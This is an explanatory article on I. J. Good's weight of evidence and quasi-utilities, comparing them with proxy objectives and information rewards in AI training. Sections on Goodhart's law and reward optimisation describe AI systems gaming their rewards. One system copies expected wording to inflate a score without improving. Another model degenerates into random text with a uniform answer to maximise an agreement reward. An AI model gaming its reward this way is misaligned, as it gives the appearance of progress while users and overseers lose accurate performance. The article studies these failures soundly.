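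For example, suppose a clerk reverses 10% of the results of test A at random. The clerk's reports are then positive for 89.2% of the sick and 50% of the healthy. Nobody can do better with these reports than with the original results, because anyone who has the originals could reverse 10% of them too. Entropy gives the same ranking. Marschak notes that a test that is more informative in Blackwell's sense always has at least as large an expected fall in entropy, and the same is true of expected weight of evidence under either hypothesis.

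The converse is false, as tests A and B show. Test B is positive for 2% of the healthy and 20% of the sick. A garbling of test A that is positive for only 2% of the healthy can be positive for at most 3.96% of the sick. It reaches that maximum by keeping 4% of A's positive results and calling everything else negative. Test B can't be garbled into test A either, because a negative result on A is far stronger evidence against the disease than any result on B. Blackwell's condition therefore doesn't rank the two tests, and the choice between them must depend on probabilities and utilities.

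A test can be at least as good as another for everyone and still often provide no evidence. In an example of DeGroot's, a measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 3 under one hypothesis and anywhere from 1 to 4 under the other. Two thirds of the time it lands between 1 and 3 and provides no evidence. Otherwise it shows for certain which hypothesis is true. Recording only whether the measurement exceeds 2 is a garbling, so it can't be more useful than the full measurement, yet it always provides a Bayes factor of 2 for one hypothesis or the other. Someone who starts at even odds and must guess will be right two thirds of the time with either test, but someone who needs certainty can get it only from the full measurement.

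### Seidenfeld's question

Teddy Seidenfeld asked what he should do with weight of evidence and raised two suggestions that he thought would fail. The first was to use it to decide when to stop collecting data, an idea he traced to John Maynard Keynes, for whom the weight of an argument grows with all the relevant evidence, favourable or not. Good agreed that his own measure could not determine when to stop, but he thought Keynes's concept "crummy" by comparison, because evidence for and against a hypothesis should count in opposite directions.

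The other suggestion was that a large enough weight might justify believing a hypothesis. Seidenfeld objected with an example in which two trials can each give 0 or 1. Two 1s and two 0s each have a 5% chance, and otherwise the results differ. If the first trial gives 1, the odds of "both are 1" rise from 1/19 to 1/9, a weight of about 3.2 decibans in favour, while the odds of "the second is 1" fall from even to 1/9, a weight of 9.5 decibans against. But the two hypotheses are equivalent once the first result is known, so the same evidence seems to count both for and against a single belief.

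Good answered that the hypotheses had different initial odds, and the evidence moved them by different amounts to the same final odds. Weight of evidence measures the change in odds, while a decision depends on the final odds. This explains the apparent contradiction, but it also means that a large weight of evidence is not by itself a reason to believe or do anything.

Good's procedure of adding the weight to the initial log-odds and then bringing in utilities explains what went wrong with test A. The patient's initial odds of disease are 1 to 9, or −9.5 decibans. The doctor should treat at odds above 1 to 4, or −6.0 decibans, so a result must supply at least 3.5 decibans to change the decision. A positive result from test B supplies 10 decibans, but one from test A supplies only 3.0. Two independent positive results from test A would supply enough, at 5.9. If the doctor can run either test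 twice independently, the pair of A tests is worth 3.34 and the pair of B tests 2.17.

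## How does the idea compare with proxy objectives and information rewards in AI?

AI developers often face a version of Good's difficulty. They may want a language model to give helpful answers, but they have no formula for helpfulness, so they train the model to maximise a measurable substitute, called a proxy objective. A common one is the score from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Quasi-utilities are also substitutes, but Good computed them from probabilities and used them to choose what to observe, whereas a proxy objective can be any measurable quantity and usually shapes how a system behaves.

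### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Researchers now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that stops tracking its goal once it becomes the target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four variants. In the regressional variant, picking the option with the highest score also favours options whose scores are too high by error. In the extremal variant, optimisation leads to unusual conditions where the proxy and the goal are no longer related as they were. In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades. In the adversarial variant, people with other aims exploit the proxy, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to claim a reward for dead ones.

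The regressional variant also applies to quasi-utilities. Suppose a test's estimated merit is its true merit plus an error, and both vary normally around zero by the same amount. A test with an estimated merit of 4 then has an expected true merit of only 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests that this variant is the easiest to overcome, because one can use Bayes's theorem to estimate the goal from the proxy. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction halves them all and leaves the ranking unchanged. If their reliability differs, the correction can change which test ranks first.

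Good's judge, who ends a trial once the odds reach a million to one, is a mild case of the extremal variant, because further evidence is worth almost nothing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. The judge faces the weak form. By Good's theorem on free evidence, someone who gathers too much evidence and then chooses the best act can expect to lose only time and money. A system that acts to maximise a proxy lacks this protection, because nobody uses the true utility to choose the final act.

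The causal and adversarial variants have no clear counterpart in Good's account of quasi-utilities. He takes the probability of each result under each hypothesis as given, so someone choosing a test cannot make its results count for more than they should. The object being tested, such as a die, also does not act to influence the result. Good considered people who might gain by misreporting when he designed payments for forecasters, but that was a separate problem from choosing an experiment.

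### How a learned reward and the goal come apart

To measure the gap between a proxy and the real goal, researchers need some way to measure the goal. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the scores of a reward model with 70 billion parameters as a stand-in for the goal. They trained much smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to predict its preferences, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers.

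They then took 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. They picked the answer that the small model scored highest among N of these, and looked up the large model's score for it. A larger N means more optimisation of the proxy. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest true gain at any N.

This peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest models, it was close to linear in √(log M), with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. A line in log M fitted almost as well (0.990), while a line in M fitted much worse (0.571). For the larger models, √(log M) fitted better than log M when the labels had no noise. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. The pattern persisted when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the preferences.

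Aouad and colleagues also derived a limit on the true gain, for a simplified case in which true scores are normally distributed:

true gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimised system's answers from the original system's, so it is an expected weight of evidence in Good's sense. It measures how strongly, on average, an answer from the optimised system indicates that it came from that system rather than the original. Picking the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to a K of about 8 natural bans, or 35 decibans.

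When K is larger than the logarithm, the data cannot support any further gain, and more optimisation may exploit the proxy's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in a 2023 experiment, which Aouad and colleagues extended, that the true reward rises roughly with √K and then declines. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports similar declines in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the process, but each round helps less than the one before.

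Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The paper also cites a case where the proxy was misleading. A change to a prompt raised a score for the quality of a system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system copied the expected wording, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

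A proxy's errors matter most among the answers that optimisation favours. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that a proxy that is wrong about the best answers can look acceptable under light optimisation, but that its performance collapses under heavier optimisation. As optimisation increases, a proxy that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly soon does nearly as well as a perfect one, even if it misgrades the rest. By the same reasoning, a quasi-utility used to choose a test can be wrong about how bad the poor tests are, provided that it ranks the good ones correctly and keeps the poor ones below them.

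### Surprise and information gain

Some AI systems maximise a reward that is itself a measure of information. These rewards are closer to Good's quasi-utilities because they too depend only on probabilities. Designers use them to make an agent (a program that acts in an environment) explore when other rewards are rare.

One such reward is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it then observed. Another is information gain, the fall in the agent's uncertainty. A coin known to be fair provides 1 bit of surprise at every flip and teaches nothing. Now take a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time. Heads and tails are equally probable on the first flip, so the surprise is again 1 bit. But the result moves the probability that the coin favours heads from 50% to either 90% or 10%. The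 entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the flip teaches 0.53 bits. In terms of surprise, Lindley's measure is

expected information gain = average surprise − average surprise if the unknown were known

For the fair coin this is 1 − 1 = 0. For the other coin it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53, because even someone who knew the bias could not predict every flip. A second flip of that coin gives only 0.21 bits of information on average, and the gain approaches zero with more flips, but the average surprise never falls below 0.47 bits.

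This difference explains the "noisy TV" problem with curiosity in artificial agents. Suppose an agent in a maze is rewarded whenever it fails to predict what it sees next, and a television on one wall shows random static. The agent can earn more by watching the static than by exploring, because the static never becomes predictable. An agent rewarded for information gain has no reason to keep watching once it knows the static is random.

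*Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) describes an agent of this second kind. The agent scores an action by averaging the information gain over the states that might follow, and the paper calls this average the action's "utility". The agent still has to estimate how much of its uncertainty it can remove, and if it mistakes randomness for something it can learn, it may watch the static anyway. Information gain also doesn't measure relevance. If the television showed old lottery results, the agent could keep learning from them without getting any closer to the exit.

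*InfoPO* (2026) applies a related reward to language-model agents that work with a user over several turns. After each turn, the training program computes the log-probability of the agent's next action twice, once given the reply the agent received and once with a blank placeholder in place of the reply. The difference is the reward for that turn. The program combines this reward with one for completing the task, and gives it more weight when the task rewards barely differ between attempts.

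This reward follows decisions more closely than entropy does. In the medical example, the doctor withholds treatment whatever the result of test A, so ordering that test would earn no reward. A positive result on test B would earn a reward because it leads the doctor to treat. But a misleading reply that prompts a wrong action also earns a reward, so training still needs the task reward.

*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to help choose which of a search agent's partial attempts to expand during training. This is closer to Good's use, because the measure helps to choose what to try, while the training objective still uses a separate reward.

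### Rewarding confidence

Other methods reward a language model for its own confidence, so nobody has to supply correct answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used a score for the model's certainty about its own output as the only reward. On mathematics problems, this worked as well as a standard method that rewards correct answers, and it carried over better to writing code.

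Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, instead rewarded a model for agreement among its own answers. The 7-billion-parameter model generated 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and each answer that matched the most common one earned a reward. At its best, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems outside the training data. With two of the three training sets, peak accuracy matched that from training on correct answers.

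The third training set was a harder collection of 17,398 problems. On it, the method reached 75% of the accuracy that training on correct answers eventually achieved. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, and its reward jumped because its answers now agreed.

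Rewarding a model for giving its majority answer can raise its confidence without evidence. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer to each. The reward pushes the model towards always being right on the first problem and always being wrong on the second. Its average accuracy stays at 50%. The entropy of its answers to each problem falls from 0.97 bits to zero, although it has learned nothing about either. The method can raise accuracy only if the majority answer is right often enough, as it seems to have been early in the experiments of Shafayat and colleagues.

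A consistent Bayesian cannot expect a rise of this kind. If someone is 60% confident in an answer, their expected confidence after seeing new evidence must also be 60%. A test that settles the question has a 60% chance of raising their confidence to 100% and a 40% chance of reducing it to zero. By Turing's theorem, they also expect the evidence to favour the truth on average. Training on majority answers moves the model's confidence from 60% to 100% whether or not the answer is right.

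Bernardo's theorem helps to show what is wrong with the incentive. Under a logarithmic payment, an honest forecaster's expected pay is minus the entropy of their beliefs. Paying minus the entropy of the report would give an honest forecaster the same expected pay, but it would also reward exaggeration, because the payment would not depend on what turns out to be true. Suppose a forecaster is 60% confident and reports 99%. Their expected logarithmic payment drops from −0.97 to −2.67, because they lose heavily when they are wrong. If they were paid minus the entropy of the report, the same exaggeration would raise their payment from −0.97 to −0.08.

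Shafayat and colleagues tested two remedies that rely on something the model cannot change during training. One used accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of the collection, to decide when to stop training. The other took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed, which made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also held off the collapse through three passes over the data. The researchers suggest that on hard problems, learning to give consistent answers is easier for a model than learning the mathematics.

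### When the model is wrong

A Bayesian is protected against misleading evidence only if the truth is among the hypotheses. Suppose someone is certain that a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time and considers the two equally likely, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on "90%" by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. In about 76% of runs of 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least four, which leaves the person with odds of more than 6,500 to 1 on one of two false hypotheses. The entropy of their beliefs has fallen almost to zero, so the experiment counts as a success when measured by information gain.

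Expected information gain has the same weakness when used to choose experiments, because it relies on the model's own predictions of the results. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) addresses this by updating beliefs with a loss function, which measures how badly each hypothesis fits the data, instead of the probability of the data under that hypothesis. This can limit the influence of extreme observations. The method then chooses experiments by their expected information gain under the new rule. In the paper's tests, this made the conclusions more robust to outliers and to wrong assumptions about noise. In the coin example, such a rule could slow the growth of false confidence, but it could not add the missing hypothesis that the coin is fair.

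### Did AI researchers take the idea from Good?

Good's term appears in research on diagnostic programs. The medical program Iliad ranked findings by information per dollar, a measure Guo called a "quasi-utility".

Madigan and Almond (1995), in *On Test Selection Strategies for Belief Networks*, studied "utility-free" ways to choose tests in belief networks, which represent probabilistic dependencies between variables. When participants in an email discussion asked whether information could have a value without utilities, Almond (1999), in *Value of information without utilities?*, replied that Good had described some information measures as quasi-utilities. Almond also recommended a later version of the paper with Madigan as a review of such work.

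Also in the discussion, Pearl (1999) recalled the statistician David Blackwell's theorem on when one source of information is better than another for everyone. Welch (1999) recalled the economist Kenneth Arrow's result that the value of information is independent of the rewards only if the utility of money is logarithmic. In that case, that value corresponds to Shannon's measure.

*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) takes the concept of weight of evidence from Good and credits him with popularising it. The paper uses it to explain AI results to people rather than as an objective.

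Good's work has had no evident influence on the research on proxy objectives. In a note on the history of Goodhart's law, Manheim and Garrabrant mention Campbell's law and the Lucas critique, two similar ideas from social science, but not Good. Aouad and colleagues cite a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the danger of optimising a badly specified objective. They do not cite Good, whose paper on the utility of experiments appeared the same year. The likeness between quasi-utilities and proxy objectives is therefore a later reader's interpretation.
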